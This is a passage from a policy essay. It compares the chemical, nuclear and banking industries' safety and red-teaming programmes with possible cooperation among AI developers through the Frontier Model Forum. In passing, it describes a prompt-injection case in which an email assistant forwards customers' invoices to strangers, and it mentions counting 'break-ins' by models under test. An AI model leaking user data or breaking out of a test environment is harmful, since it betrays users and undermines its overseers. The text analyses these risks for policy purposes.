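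Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. This verdict is much more favourable than the one on the chemical industry's programme, but the evidence for it is weaker. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join a programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. There were no American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. The regulator was also changing its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the accident itself gave operators strong reasons to be more careful. Rees's account gives good grounds for thinking that INPO helped, but nobody can estimate its effect as a percentage, as economists have for Responsible Care.

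Nuclear operators could also help each other without losing business. King and Lenox note that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility in Georgia wasn't going to lose customers by teaching one in Illinois how to run its reactor better.

### Banks that let testers attack them

CBEST is the closest of these programmes to AI red teaming. A threat-intelligence company first works out who is likely to attack a particular bank, and how. Separate testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems, and only a few of its staff know about the exercise. The bank plans how to fix the weaknesses the testers found, and its regulators check its progress.

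Under this arrangement, the bank can't choose a weak attacker without its supervisors noticing, and it can't ignore the findings. The Bank of England publishes common weaknesses from these exercises without naming the firms, so other banks can check for the same faults and the tested bank isn't embarrassed in front of its customers. A bank in CBEST is still under pressure to improve, unlike the developers in MLCommons' anonymous results, because its supervisor knows whose results they are.

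The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU in 2018 so that authorities in different countries could run such tests in a similar way. The EU then wrote the approach into its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms that the authorities select must now undergo such a test at least every three years.

In this case, a testing practice did become a shared framework and then a legal duty, as the founders of the Frontier Model Forum hope theirs will. But central banks led the process from the start, and a bank invited by its own supervisor isn't volunteering in the usual sense. Anonymous findings also can't show whether tested banks suffer fewer successful attacks than untested ones. The schemes are good evidence that companies will accept realistic attacks on their live systems and that regulators can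 spread the lessons safely, but much weaker evidence about how much security improves.

### Which conditions AI companies share

Inspection alone achieved little in the chemical industry, where auditors looked at management systems and the industry association was reluctant to punish anyone. INPO's inspectors looked at how people ran the plant, and CBEST's testers try to break into companies' systems. In both cases, someone with real power over the company learns the result. The best-supported improvement, the fall in chemical accidents, came before outside inspection became compulsory, but chemical companies themselves stood to lose from an explosion.

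AI companies have similarly mixed incentives. A developer whose email assistant forwards customers' invoices to strangers will lose sales, so it has a commercial reason to adopt a competitor's defence against prompt injection. If its model helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. Shared practice will probably spread faster for prompt injection than for weapons misuse, where inspection and penalties matter more.

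The developers are also hostages of each other to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete for the same customers, and each might hope that a scandal at a rival would mainly hurt that rival. Outside the EU and a few American states, they also mostly lack a regulator that can shut anything down.

Six companies belong to the Forum, which makes it far easier for them to inspect one another than it would have been for 1,500 chemical firms. But with so few members, researchers could hardly measure the effect of membership, and anonymous findings wouldn't stay anonymous for long. The many firms that build products on other companies' models look more like the chemical industry, since plenty of them are small and little known. A scheme like CBEST could publish their common failures without identifying any of them.

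AI also changes too quickly for these programmes' timetables. Responsible Care took about 16 years to require outside auditors. A bank can learn from a two-year-old test because much of its computer system will still be in use, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. A developer would need to test each major model, and probably test again when it gives an existing model new tools.

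Measurement is the hardest thing to reproduce in AI. Economists could compare Responsible Care's members with non-members only because a law made every plant report its emissions in pounds. They found that members were not cutting emissions faster. AI has no equivalent unit of harm, and attack success rates depend too much on the attacker to serve as one. Governments could start with events that are easier to count, such as break-ins by models under test, and require every developer to report them in the same form. Without records from both members and non-members, a similar AI programme could run for a decade before anyone noticed that its members were doing no better than the rest.
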